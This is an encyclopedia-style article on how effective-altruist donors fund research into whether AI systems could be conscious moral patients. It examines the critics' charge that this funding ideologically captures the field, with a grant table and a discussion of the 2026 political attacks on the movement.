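# Effective-altruist funding of digital minds research and the charge of ideological capture

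## Digital minds research and the donors who pay for it

Digital minds research is the study of whether AI systems could have minds that matter morally, and of what people should do while nobody knows the answer. The field uses "digital mind" to mean an AI system or other computer-based system that might be conscious, have feelings, or have interests of its own, so a chatbot can be a subject of this research even if it turns out to feel nothing. Philosophers have argued about machine minds for decades, but the organised field is young and small. Much of the money set aside for it comes from donors in or near the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

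### What the field asks

One factual question is whether an AI system could be conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) explain the term by contrasting a person's conscious visual experience of a screen with the brain's regulation of hormones, which the person does not experience. Sentience is narrower and covers only experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain.

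That report, which has nineteen authors, drew fourteen "indicator properties" from several leading scientific theories of consciousness, each of which at least one theory treats as necessary for consciousness. It then checked existing AI systems against the list and found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of 2023, and no obvious barrier to building one. Opinion on the first finding has changed little. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) reports broad agreement among scientists that current AI systems are not conscious, and far less agreement on why.

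Settling the facts would still leave the moral question of what makes a being a moral patient. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, as a dog's do. AI welfare is what would be good or bad for an AI system itself, if it is a moral patient. Philosophers disagree about what qualifies a being as one. The *Research Agenda* of New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy reports that some experts require sentience, others think any consciousness is enough, and others think robust agency is enough, which is roughly the ability to set and pursue one's own goals. If agency is enough, an AI system that plans and acts on its plans could be a moral patient without feeling anything.

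*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) combines a moral premise with a factual one. The moral premise is that anything conscious is a moral patient. The factual premise is that certain computational features are enough for consciousness, and that some AI systems will have those features within roughly a decade. Long and colleagues claim only a "realistic, non-negligible possibility" that both premises are true. They make a parallel argument with robust agency in place of consciousness, and conclude that AI companies should begin with cheap and proportionate precautions.

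Deciding how to act under that much uncertainty is hard because people can err in two directions. They can treat a moral patient as an object, which Long and colleagues compare with the treatment of farmed animals, or they can treat an object as a moral patient, spending resources on it that humans and animals need and perhaps giving it legal and political rights that it could use against human interests. The first mistake is often far worse with animals, so caution favors treating them as moral patients. With AI, both mistakes could do grave harm, so erring on the side of caution gives very little guidance. The NYU researchers also raise questions of degree, such as whether a robotic elephant would have a greater capacity for welfare than a robotic ant, if both had some.

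Digital minds research draws on several disciplines. Philosophers of mind and neuroscientists study consciousness, machine learning researchers study what happens inside AI systems, ethicists study moral standing, and legal scholars and social scientists study how courts, companies and the public might respond. The faculty of the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy includes David Chalmers, the philosopher who formulated the "hard problem" of consciousness, as well as a professor of property law and a professor of marketing.

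### Computation or living biology

Whether a computer could be conscious depends largely on whether computational functionalism is true. This is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the physical material. Klatzmann and Doerig describe a case in which surgeons replace a part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness with a computer chip that processes information just as the lost tissue did. The patient goes on talking, behaving and reporting experiences as before. A functionalist concludes that the patient is as conscious as before, since the computations are the same. If silicon can replace one part of a brain without loss of consciousness, the functionalist sees no reason in principle why it could not replace the whole brain, or why a machine that never had a brain could not be conscious.

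Butlin and colleagues describe functionalism as a mainstream but disputed position. They adopted it as a working hypothesis for pragmatic reasons. If it is true, conscious AI is possible in principle, and studying how an AI system works can help show whether the system is conscious. Their finding about near-term systems therefore holds only if functionalism is true.

The main rival is biological naturalism, the view that consciousness needs living biology. A biological naturalist can say that the experience of the patient with the chip has changed or disappeared, even though the patient still insists on having it. Klatzmann and Doerig grant that this could be true but object that no experiment could support it, because every test of consciousness relies on what people report or do, and by hypothesis neither has changed. They take more seriously a version in which living tissue processes information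 in ways that no chip can match. Scientists can test that version, but in Klatzmann and Doerig's view nobody has yet shown that any single feature is both unique to living things and necessary for consciousness.

Functionalists disagree about which computations make a system conscious, so accepting functionalism does not settle which machines are conscious. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a mental state is conscious when it reaches a central hub that makes it available to the rest of the system. *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book draft, applies the simplest version of the theory to a self-driving car with several input and output modules, a memory store and a hub connecting them. On that version, the car is conscious. Anyone who doubts this has to reject the simplest version or add a condition to it.

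Specialists are divided over whether AI could be conscious, though many think it could. Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously*, a news article on the 2024 report, cites a survey of members of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness in which 67% of respondents said that machines definitely or probably could have consciousness. In a separate survey, 39% of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that future AI systems will be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a prominent sceptic, thinks conscious AI is far off and may be impossible, but still thinks it unwise to dismiss the possibility.

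### Why effective altruists took an interest

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and cost-effectiveness to decide how to do the most good. An AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces EA to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that someone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices to save lives abroad, because distance should not matter. In 2007 two financial professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell to measure how much good charities do per dollar. Two years later the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away at least a tenth of their income. The movement's three main causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk.

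Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its defenders argue that future people count as much as people alive now and may vastly outnumber them. Brian Berkey of the University of Pennsylvania told AFP that the view came to play a "very central role" in effective altruism.

People with these commitments can easily come to take an interest in digital minds. Singer argued that distance should not matter morally. The NYU centre's agenda includes the question of whether the material a being is made of should matter, and someone who already agrees with Singer about distance is likely to find it easy to accept that material should not matter either.

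The method for choosing causes also favours digital minds. Coefficient Giving (2025), the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, compares possible causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further funding could achieve). Digital minds do well on neglectedness. In its 2026 *Request for Proposals*, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy named the small number of people working on the topic as the main bottleneck. In a 2025 announcement, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, one of its grantmakers wrote that the area had for years seemed to him "seriously overlooked".

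The case for the importance of digital minds rests on how many there could be. Training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has trained one can run a great many copies. Long and colleagues point out that if such a system were a moral patient, the scale of the problem could grow by orders of magnitude almost at once, which cannot happen with animals. They also think that people could come to use more AI systems than animals. A donor who multiplies the number of beings by the chance that they matter can then get a very large figure even when the chance is very small. As an invented example, a billion systems with a one in a hundred chance of being moral patients would amount to ten million expected moral patients. The result depends on that probability, which no one can reliably estimate.

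Timing gives longtermists a further reason to fund this research. Longview warns in its call that society may soon make lasting choices, deliberately or not, about the position of AI systems in it. If early laws and habits last, work done before they are established is worth more than the same work done later.

Tractability is the weakest part of the case for funding digital minds research. Longview itself says that no reliable method exists for determining whether an AI system is sentient. The Sentience Institute (2022), a nonprofit in the field, nevertheless planned to present digital minds to effective altruists as a "highly neglected, tractable cause area" of extremely large scale, a description that nearly repeats the wording of Coefficient Giving's three criteria.

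### How the money moves

Money for digital minds research passes through up to three kinds of body. A donor owns the money. An adviser looks for promising projects and recommends grants, and may pool several donors' money. A recipient does the research or organises others to do it.

The most important donor in the history of this field is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving advises Good Ventures, its largest funder, and increasingly other donors on which grants to make. According to GiveWell (2017), Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became an independent organisation in June 2017.

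Press coverage tends to treat donor and adviser as one. They work closely, but the donor makes the final decision, so an adviser's staff can believe a subject is worth funding and still have no money for it. While its adviser was still called Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. It said that it had made this decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff. The announcement did not name the sub-causes, but Good Ventures said it hoped other donors would take up some of the work.

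Longview Philanthropy is an adviser that pools money from several donors and runs open calls for applicants. In 2025 it invited applications with two other funders, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund, under the name *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work*. The Navigation Fund has since passed its part of this work to the Astera Institute. Longview also launched its own *Digital Sentience Fund* for research and public education on the subject. Coefficient Giving, a separate adviser, gave Longview general operating support in its early days.

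University centres, one of two kinds of recipient, employ or support academics inside an existing institution. The NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, which studies the minds and moral standing of animals and AI systems, opened as a programme in 2022 and became a permanent centre in 2024 with an endowment from The Navigation Fund and Polaris Ventures. An endowment yields income every year, which makes a centre less dependent on new grants.

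The other recipients are small nonprofits. Eleos AI studies the possible wellbeing and moral status of AI systems, and it had three people when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed its founder, Robert Long, in November 2025. Rethink Priorities, which has roots in effective altruism, studies which animals and AI systems might be conscious, among other topics. The Sentience Institute does empirical research on digital minds, including how people perceive them. Centres and nonprofits often work together. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, for example, was a joint project of Eleos AI and the NYU centre.

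Effective altruist (EA) money is rarely a project's only funding. Butlin and Long ran the workshops for their 2023 report with support from Effective Ventures, an umbrella organisation for EA projects, and the EA Long-Term Future Fund, while a grant from Open Philanthropy supported four of their co-authors. One of those four also had a European Research Council grant, and other co-authors had funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation or from Wellcome and the Royal Society. The group adopted computational functionalism as its working hypothesis and gave a reason unrelated to donors. A critic could still ask whether a group with other funders would have chosen a different hypothesis. Critics of effective altruism make a similar complaint about its funding in general, which they call ideological capture. Their concern is that the money shapes what the field studies and concludes.

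## What the charge of ideological capture says

A field is ideologically captured when its agenda or conclusions depend more on its funders' shared worldview than on evidence and argument. The charge has a weak form, agenda capture, in which the funders' views settle which questions researchers study, and a strong form, conclusion capture, in which those views also settle the answers. The two are easy to confuse. A field with a captured agenda could still be right about everything it studied. Conclusion capture is more serious because it gives outsiders a reason to discount what the field's researchers report.

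Saying that a field "depends on" a worldview means that the field would have developed differently without it. Suppose the evidence about AI systems were the same as it is today, but the donors had all been biological naturalists. If researchers would then have studied metabolism and brain tissue instead of chatbots, the field's agenda depended on its donors. If they would have studied the same chatbots but published a different verdict, the field's conclusions depended on its donors. Nobody can rerun the history of a field, so in practice a critic has to compare the funded researchers with people paid by someone else.

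Some dependence on funders is ordinary. Researchers cannot decide what is worth studying from evidence alone, and no one accuses a cancer charity of capture for funding cancer research. Agenda capture begins when researchers have good reasons to study something else, but those reasons make no difference because funders do not find them persuasive. Conclusions reached under capture can still be true, since the funders may have been right from the start.

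### Conflicts of interest and shared beliefs

A funder has a financial conflict of interest when it profits from a particular result. A drug company that pays the institute testing its drugs has one, even if the drugs work and the scientists are honest. Readers know to be suspicious of results that favor the drugs. A donor who gives for moral reasons may gain nothing whatever the research finds, so the usual safeguard of requiring researchers to disclose who could profit is not much help.

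Some ties are personal. When Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Robert Long of Eleos AI for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the EA movement, she told listeners she had a conflict of interest because she was his friend and sat on the Eleos board. A shared worldview is harder to disclose than ties like these, because the people who hold it mostly experience it as common sense.

Capture also differs from a community funding work that reflects its own beliefs. Churches pay theologians and trade unions pay labour economists, but outsiders know who funds this work and can read rival work funded by others. Donor behaviour that is innocent in a large field can therefore amount to capture in a small one, where such rival work may be scarce.

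### Three test cases

If a donor funds only researchers who already agree with her and never interferes with their work, she is selecting researchers without influencing what they say. If she pays for a small part of a large field, she has only supported a school of thought. But if she pays for nearly all of it, the field's published conclusions depend on her worldview, because a donor with other convictions would have funded other people. The definition counts this as capture, including capture of the field's conclusions, even though no researcher has changed a word to please her. Capture is therefore a property of the field, and showing that each researcher is honest does not rebut the charge.

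The donor's hiring makes agreement among her researchers useless as evidence. Suppose 60% of philosophers would say conscious AI is possible if it is, and 30% would say so if it isn't. Hearing one randomly chosen philosopher say it is possible then doubles the odds that it is. But the donor hires only philosophers who say it is possible, so all her researchers would say so in either case, and hearing them doesn't change the odds. Their arguments may still be good, and a reader can judge those on their merits.

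Selecting for agreement with computational functionalism can do harm because the evidence is nowhere near settling whether it is true. A geology funder can turn away people who think the Earth is flat because the evidence has already settled that question.

If the donor also funds her opponents, paying functionalists and biological naturalists alike, the field is much less likely to arrive at her answer merely because it is hers. But she can still control which questions get studied. Both sides would be arguing about whether chatbots could be conscious, while someone who thinks the real issue is how companies profit from chatbots that merely seem conscious would still have no grant. A lot also depends on who picks the opponents and how much they get, since one sceptic invited to a conference has far less support than a laboratory funded for ten years.

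The last case is a field with a single neutral funder. Funding concentration, the degree to which a field's money comes from a few independent decision-makers, is as high as it can be here, but there is no ideological capture because there is no worldview for the field to depend on. One mistaken rejection could still end a whole line of research, but that is a separate problem, so a critic who points out only how few the donors are has not addressed ideology.

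A neutral funder probably could not exist, because even a funder who follows a formula has to choose it, and that choice reflects the funder's values. An October 2026 essay in The New Republic, which criticizes effective altruism from the left, gives an example from cancer research. A funder who counts every life equally will put comparatively more money into cancers that affect older adults, while one who counts the years a patient lives after treatment will put much more into childhood cancer.

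### The charge as an argument

The charge concerns EA-aligned funders. These are donors or grantmakers that state EA or longtermist aims, or that select grants mainly through people from the movement. Put as an argument, it has four premises:

1. A few EA-aligned funders supply most of the money set aside for digital minds research.
2. These funders share a worldview.
3. Their money selects people and questions according to that worldview.
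4. The field's conclusions therefore differ from those that differently funded researchers would reach.

If all four are true, the field is in a state of ideological capture in the strong sense.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough for agenda capture, and the argument needs all three. If other funders supplied most of the money, a researcher whom EA donors turned down could seek funding elsewhere. If the donors disagreed with each other, their preferences would tend to cancel out. And if they awarded grants by lottery, their worldview could not shape the field.

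Conclusion capture does not follow from premises 1 to 3, despite the "therefore" in premise 4. Suppose a few like-minded EA donors pay for nearly all the work on whether today's chatbots are conscious, and fund only functionalists to do it. The functionalists report that no current system is a strong candidate. A group of biological naturalists with government money then examines the same systems and reports the same thing for its own reasons. The donors would have selected both the researchers and the questions without changing the conclusions. This scenario is plausible, given how widely scientists agree that current AI systems are not conscious.

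A skewed research agenda can produce skewed conclusions. If nobody funds studies of what living tissue contributes to consciousness, evidence for biological naturalism never builds up, and an honest reviewer of the literature will find mostly functionalist results. Whether this has happened depends on what the missing studies would have found. If they would have found no such evidence, the reviewer would have reached the same view anyway. Premise 4 is therefore a separate factual claim that needs its own evidence. That evidence has to show both that conclusions differ and that funding caused the difference, because philosophers who trained in the same few departments might share an assumption regardless of who funded them.

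### Critics of longtermism and of AI safety funding

Most people who make the charge direct it at more than digital minds research. In the public talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, given in April, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) calls longtermism the main ideological instrument by which AI companies present their work as philanthropy. She says it lets them treat artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with human-level intelligence in all or most domains) as so important that present harms look minor. She notes that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, and that the institute received $14 million from Elon Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She argues that such money buys intellectual credibility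 and access to power.

Crary's history fits selection better than influence. She traces longtermism to 1990s email lists on which transhumanists, who want technology to carry people beyond the human condition, discussed superhuman intelligence. She says these ideas were circulating in Silicon Valley decades before anyone wrote a longtermist book. The donors, then, paid for ideas that they or people around them already liked. That is enough for her to explain how a theory she considers bad became prominent. Her case against the theory itself doesn't rest on its funding. She argues that adding up wellbeing across the far future hides injustices that only a society's history can reveal.

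Digital minds appear in the talk as the "digital descendants" of humanity who fill the galaxies in longtermist visions. Crary objects to letting their projected wellbeing outweigh harm to people now. She does not discuss research on whether an AI system could be conscious, but one of her remedies, keeping private money out of education, would also apply to that research. On that principle, the private endowment of New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy would be objectionable whatever its researchers concluded.

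Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a similar complaint, with more attention to method, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They think longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because both suit Silicon Valley's ambitions, and they cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also describe an "illusion of neutrality". Expected-value calculations can include a trillion future lives, but they have no good way to include dignity or rights that nobody may trade away. Anyone who does ethics with such calculations will therefore give those concerns less weight without having argued against them.

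Loi and colleagues make a stronger case about method than about influence. As evidence of influence, they report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that effective altruists had access, but Loi and colleagues offer no evidence that the fellow changed anything the senator did. They mention digital beings once, in an endnote listing the challenges that two longtermist writers want governments to prepare for.

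*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, by Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), is a social science study of the movement that draws on more than 200 interviews. They find that effective altruists want to direct the production of knowledge and redraw the boundaries of expert communities. One example concerns "neglected tropical diseases", a label charities had coined to set certain diseases apart from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which drew far more money. Max Dalton, later the director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, grouped them all together because HIV, tuberculosis and malaria were also underfunded compared with other diseases. An outsider to the field had changed what "neglected" meant in it, and Giving What We Can used his work to justify its ranking of charities.

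This is good evidence that effective altruists try to do what premise 3 describes, though the study's three cases are in other fields (tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety). The same interviews make premise 2 look less simple. Taillandier and colleagues found two opposed ideals of philanthropy inside the movement, one that bets on disruptive breakthroughs and one that expects steady progress under expert management. Some interviewees doubted the movement's own numbers, and one called the large expected values of longtermism "magic numbers". The study's survey of earlier criticism cites a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two of the movement's best-known critics, alongside another that calls effective altruism the "secular religion" of Silicon Valley elites. That complaint, too, is about the movement at large.

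Effective altruists have also made the charge against themselves, under the name of structural capture. They worry that staff of the AI company Anthropic, many of whom have links to the movement, will donate fortunes made from the company to the organisations meant to keep watch on it. On this view, recipients are captured as soon as they lose the ability to publish findings that would hurt their donors, even if no such finding has yet come up. This test is broader than one based on actual conclusions. The worry is also partly about profit, since the donors' wealth depends on how the company does, so it is closer to the case of the drug company than to a charge about ideology.

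### The political attacks of 2026

In September 2026 the dispute spread from academic debate to the US government. Several leaders of AI companies had called for slower development, and the Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, traced the push for AI safety to a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said organisations with EA links belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that campaigns for tougher regulation. Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an online campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology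 officer of the defence contractor Palantir, likened the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026).

Digital minds came up in a memo that circulated in the White House that month. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The adviser accuses effective altruists of ranking "shrimp over families" and "possible machine minds over Americans". The memo's list of alarming ideas includes abortion, veganism and civil-rights-like protections for "digital minds".

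The adviser's objection is a weak argument about research because it is aimed at what effective altruists care about. If it is accurate, it supports premise 2, that they share a worldview, and adds that many Americans would dislike that worldview, but it doesn't show whether a study of AI consciousness is sound. Sacks comes closer to the charge because he describes organisations whose shared outlook drives their work, but the work he means is lobbying for regulation. The attackers also have a stake, since the administration wants faster AI development. Critics call the campaign a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

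Effective altruists answered mostly by pointing to their other work. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Peter Singer says he at first took the Defense Department's post for satire. He lists the movement's work on poverty and animals, and attributes the administration's anger to the movement's concern with catastrophic risk. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report from November, Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says global health and development has received much more money than AI for many years.

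Robinson's point is a fair reply to people who think that effective altruism is only about AI, but it does not answer the charge about digital minds. Capture depends on how much of a field's income comes from the donor, and a small part of a large donor's spending can be most of the income of a field with a few dozen researchers. A more relevant remark in the same report comes from Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit and who rejected the idea that the movement is monolithic, saying that people can interpret its values differently. If that is true of the donors who pay for digital minds research, it weakens premise 2.

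### Critics who name AI consciousness research

Crary, Loi and colleagues, and the US officials do not discuss the funding of research on AI consciousness, so a good deal of the charge against this field comes from arguments about other subjects. Loi and colleagues' objection to false precision applies at least as well to the expected-value case for digital minds, which rests on a probability that no one has measured. Some of the same funders, such as Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, are also involved. But evidence that donors built up AI safety institutes or placed a fellow in the Senate is not evidence about what philosophers of mind conclude.

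Other critics do write about AI minds, but they attack the ideas, and their objections don't depend on who pays for the research. Sibarium's *‘Suicidal Compassion’* (2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, criticizes Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who had written in 2025 that AI systems might soon be conscious, and that treating them as property could be a moral catastrophe comparable to slavery. The Center for Reducing Suffering names the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman as a leading critic of AI welfare, and reports a wider complaint that Anthropic's interest in the subject distracts from urgent human concerns.

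*Exorcising the Ghost in the Machine*, a 2026 essay and interview in the online newsletter Beneath the Chip, connects the research to the money. The essayist describes a small circle of Eleos, the NYU centre, Anthropic's model welfare programme and the philosopher Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics. Its members move between these institutions and write papers together; Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's programme, came from Eleos. The essayist says that most of the early money came from Coefficient Giving, followed by grants from Anthropic in 2025 and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026. The essayist also traces the circle's shared method to effective altruism, and says it combines computational functionalism, expected-value calculation and an ethics that judges acts by their effects on welfare.

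That covers premises 1 to 3 almost exactly. On premise 4 the essayist is more cautious, granting that a shared outlook is "not necessarily detrimental to the field's validity" but objecting that in so small a group "independent validation is structurally difficult". For example, 90% of researchers in the field reportedly said in a survey that AI consciousness was possible, but that figure may reflect shared starting points more than separate judgements. This is the problem with counting opinions among people whom one donor hired. The 67% found among members of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness is lower, but the questions and the groups differ, so the gap can't be attributed to money.

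The essayist comes close to premise 4 in discussing the 2023 report by Butlin, Long and colleagues. All of the report's indicators come from computational theories. The essayist argues that AI systems will therefore tend to satisfy them, and that the researchers will tend to conclude that such systems are probably conscious. But the report found that no system of 2023 was a strong candidate for consciousness, which counts against this argument. A better objection would be that the report found no obvious barrier to building a conscious AI, a conclusion that a biological naturalist would dispute. Even then, the essayist would have to show that the choice of theories came from the donors. The essay describes the funding and the choice of theories but doesn't show that one led to the other.

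Anil Seth, whom the essayist interviews, wants functionalists to argue for their assumption instead of asking what else could be true. He does not blame funders. He recalls that a few years ago, people who were inclined towards functionalism "anyway" often took it for granted, which suggests that some of them brought the habit with them. Asked whether Butlin, Long and their co-authors had engaged with critics, Seth said that he had spoken with Long and Sebo several times and that views in the debate now vary widely. He called it "major progress" that the 2023 report had at least named functionalism as an assumption.

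## How much of the money comes from a few donors

Premise 1 holds that a few EA-aligned funders supply most of the money set aside for digital minds research. Checking this requires the total funding for the field, which nobody publishes. Donors file these grants under AI safety or animal welfare, nonprofits can accept gifts without naming the givers, and Longview Philanthropy opened the field's first large call for applicants without announcing a budget. The available list of grants is therefore partial, and any share calculated from it depends heavily on which grants count as digital minds research and which donors count as EA-aligned.

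### The grants on record

Two grants from 2021 were explicitly for research on AI consciousness and moral patienthood. The Université de Montréal got $210,552 in September, according to Good Ventures' *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. Mila, a machine learning institute in the same city, got $237,931 in November, according to Open Philanthropy's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. Both grants paid for postdoctoral researchers, students, publications and workshops. The two institutions worked with each other and with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but neither grant record gives a sum for Oxford. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report* (2025) describes the Oxford institute, which has since closed, as an affiliate that shared the charity's offices, and says the charity had at times made grants to its affiliates.

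Open Philanthropy filed both Montreal grants under "potential risks from advanced AI", the heading it had also used for a $2.4 million grant to Mila for technical safety research. It filed two grants to Rethink Priorities under farm animal welfare. These totaled $315,500 over two years and funded work on moral patienthood and moral weight (how much one being's welfare counts compared with another's). According to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research*, a copy of the grant record, Open Philanthropy wanted to compare opportunities within farm animal welfare and set priorities across causes. The work is relevant to digital minds, but it may have had little to do with AI.

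The largest gift is the $6 million endowment of New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy. The centre's announcement, *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy*, lists $5 million from The Navigation Fund and $1 million from Polaris Ventures (now Macroscopic Ventures). Daily Nous' *NYU Receives $6 Million for Mind, Ethics, & Policy Center* (2024) gives the same figures. The centre studies animals as well as AI systems, and its director, Jeff Sebo, also runs or helps to run two animal programmes at the university, so a good part of the income may go to work on animals. An endowment is also hard to compare with an ordinary grant. If the centre spent 4% of it a year (an assumed but typical rate), it would have $240,000 annually, about as much as Mila received in one grant.

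Eleos AI's funding is harder to trace because its donors are undisclosed. Tax-return data compiled by Siviq show revenue of $762,250 and expenses of $299,995, and Impala's *Eleos AI Research Inc* dates a budget of that size to 2024. Eleos reported no income from services or investments and only $250 of other income, so nearly all its revenue must have come from gifts and grants. It ended the year with a surplus of $462,255, enough for another year and a half at the same spending rate.

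In the table, "undisclosed" means that the available record gives no name or sum, and "unverified" means that no reliable record supports an entry.

| Date | Donor or adviser | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Rethink Priorities | $315,500 over two years | Moral patienthood and moral weight |
| September 2021 | Good Ventures, advised by Open Philanthropy | Université de Montréal | $210,552 | AI consciousness and moral patienthood |
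| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Mila | $237,931 | AI consciousness and moral patienthood |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Humanity Institute | Undisclosed, if any | Collaboration on the Montreal research |
| By 2023 | Effective Ventures and the EA Long-Term Future Fund | Workshops led by Butlin and Long | Undisclosed | The 2023 report on AI consciousness |
| By 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Four co-authors of that report | Undisclosed | Research support, possibly from the Montreal grants |
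| May 2024 | The Navigation Fund | NYU centre | $5,000,000 | Endowment for work on animals and AI |
| May 2024 | Polaris Ventures | NYU centre | $1,000,000 | Endowment for work on animals and AI |
| 2024 | Undisclosed | Eleos AI | About $762,000 | All gifts and grants for the year |
| 2025 | Manifund | AI, Animals and Digital Minds conference | $17,000 | Field building |
| 2025 | Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund | Successful applicants | Total undisclosed | Research, applied work and career changes |
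| 2026 | Longview | Successful applicants | Total undisclosed | Research, applied work and career development |
| Unverified | Unverified | Sentience Institute | Unverified | Unverified |

The smallest entry comes from Longterm Wiki's *AI Animals and Digital Minds 2025*, a record the wiki has marked as needing attention. Anthropic and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund are left out because their amounts are unverified, although the essay in Beneath the Chip names both as recent funders.

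The entries with both a named donor and a published sum total about $6.8 million, of which the NYU endowment accounts for $6 million. Grants explicitly limited to AI minds total only $448,483, all recommended by Open Philanthropy. Neither total covers the whole field, but critics can use the narrower one to say that a single funder paid for everything, while defenders can use the broader one to say that Open Philanthropy supplied about a ninth of the money.

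### Longview's calls of 2025 and 2026

The missing totals matter most for Longview's two funding calls. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* describes the 2025 consortium as the first large-scale funding call specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. It offered money for applied projects, research fellowships and career changes. Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* offered one or two years of funding, at $55,000 to $100,000 a year for people paid through a university and $80,000 to $125,000 a year for people paid directly.

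After the round closed, Longview Philanthropy reported that about $2.5 million in proposals it had vetted still lacked funding, enough to pay for twenty one-year fellowships at the highest stipend. Longview says it directed more than $50 million in 2025 across all its causes, but does not say how much went to digital minds.

The unfunded proposals complicate Longview's view that the field's main bottleneck is a shortage of people. A field can have too few researchers and still lack the money to fund all the good ones who apply. But the $2.5 million in unfunded proposals shows that one more willing donor could have increased the amount of research immediately, as a critic should expect in a field that depends on few funders.

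The 2026 call was broader, and Longview named no partner donors. Longview Philanthropy expected typical grants for applied work to start between $50,000 and $2 million, and offered fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year. Future Impact Group, an organisation that connects fellows with established researchers, was to help review applications for the career development fellowships. The deadline moved from 10 July to 24 July, according to *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*. Longview did not state the total budget, and multiplying the upper grant figure by a guessed number of winners would not give a useful estimate of it.

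Longview may have better evidence about dependence than any grant list. In both years it asked applicants what they would do if it turned them down. The 2025 fellowship form also asked those who expected to find money elsewhere to name the likely source and estimate their chances. If most applicants said they would leave the field, that would strongly support premise 1, although applicants have a reason to overstate their dependence. Even an anonymized summary of the answers would be useful.

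### Which donors are EA-aligned

Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving clearly qualify as EA-aligned. Coefficient Giving describes its mission as "cost-effective, high-impact giving" and says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014. The mission statement alone is weak evidence, because few foundations would say they wanted anything else. Coefficient Giving's origin as a partnership with GiveWell is better evidence, and so is the way Dustin Moskovitz talks about the money. In a public discussion in 2024, he worried about damage to the "EA brand" and hoped that more donors would benefit "the general EA project".

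Longview counts as an effective-altruist funder because of its aims. It says the projects it supported in 2025 were meant to reduce catastrophic and existential risks, which are central longtermist concerns. It also announces its funding calls on digital minds on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

Macroscopic Ventures is another donor, and gave away around $30 million in 2025. Its entry in the effective altruism movement's online wiki, *Macroscopic Ventures*, lists its aims as improving AI welfare and reducing existential risks from conflict and from the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people. A job advertisement it posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance*, described a team of fourteen that would put up to $100 million in a year into grants and investments.

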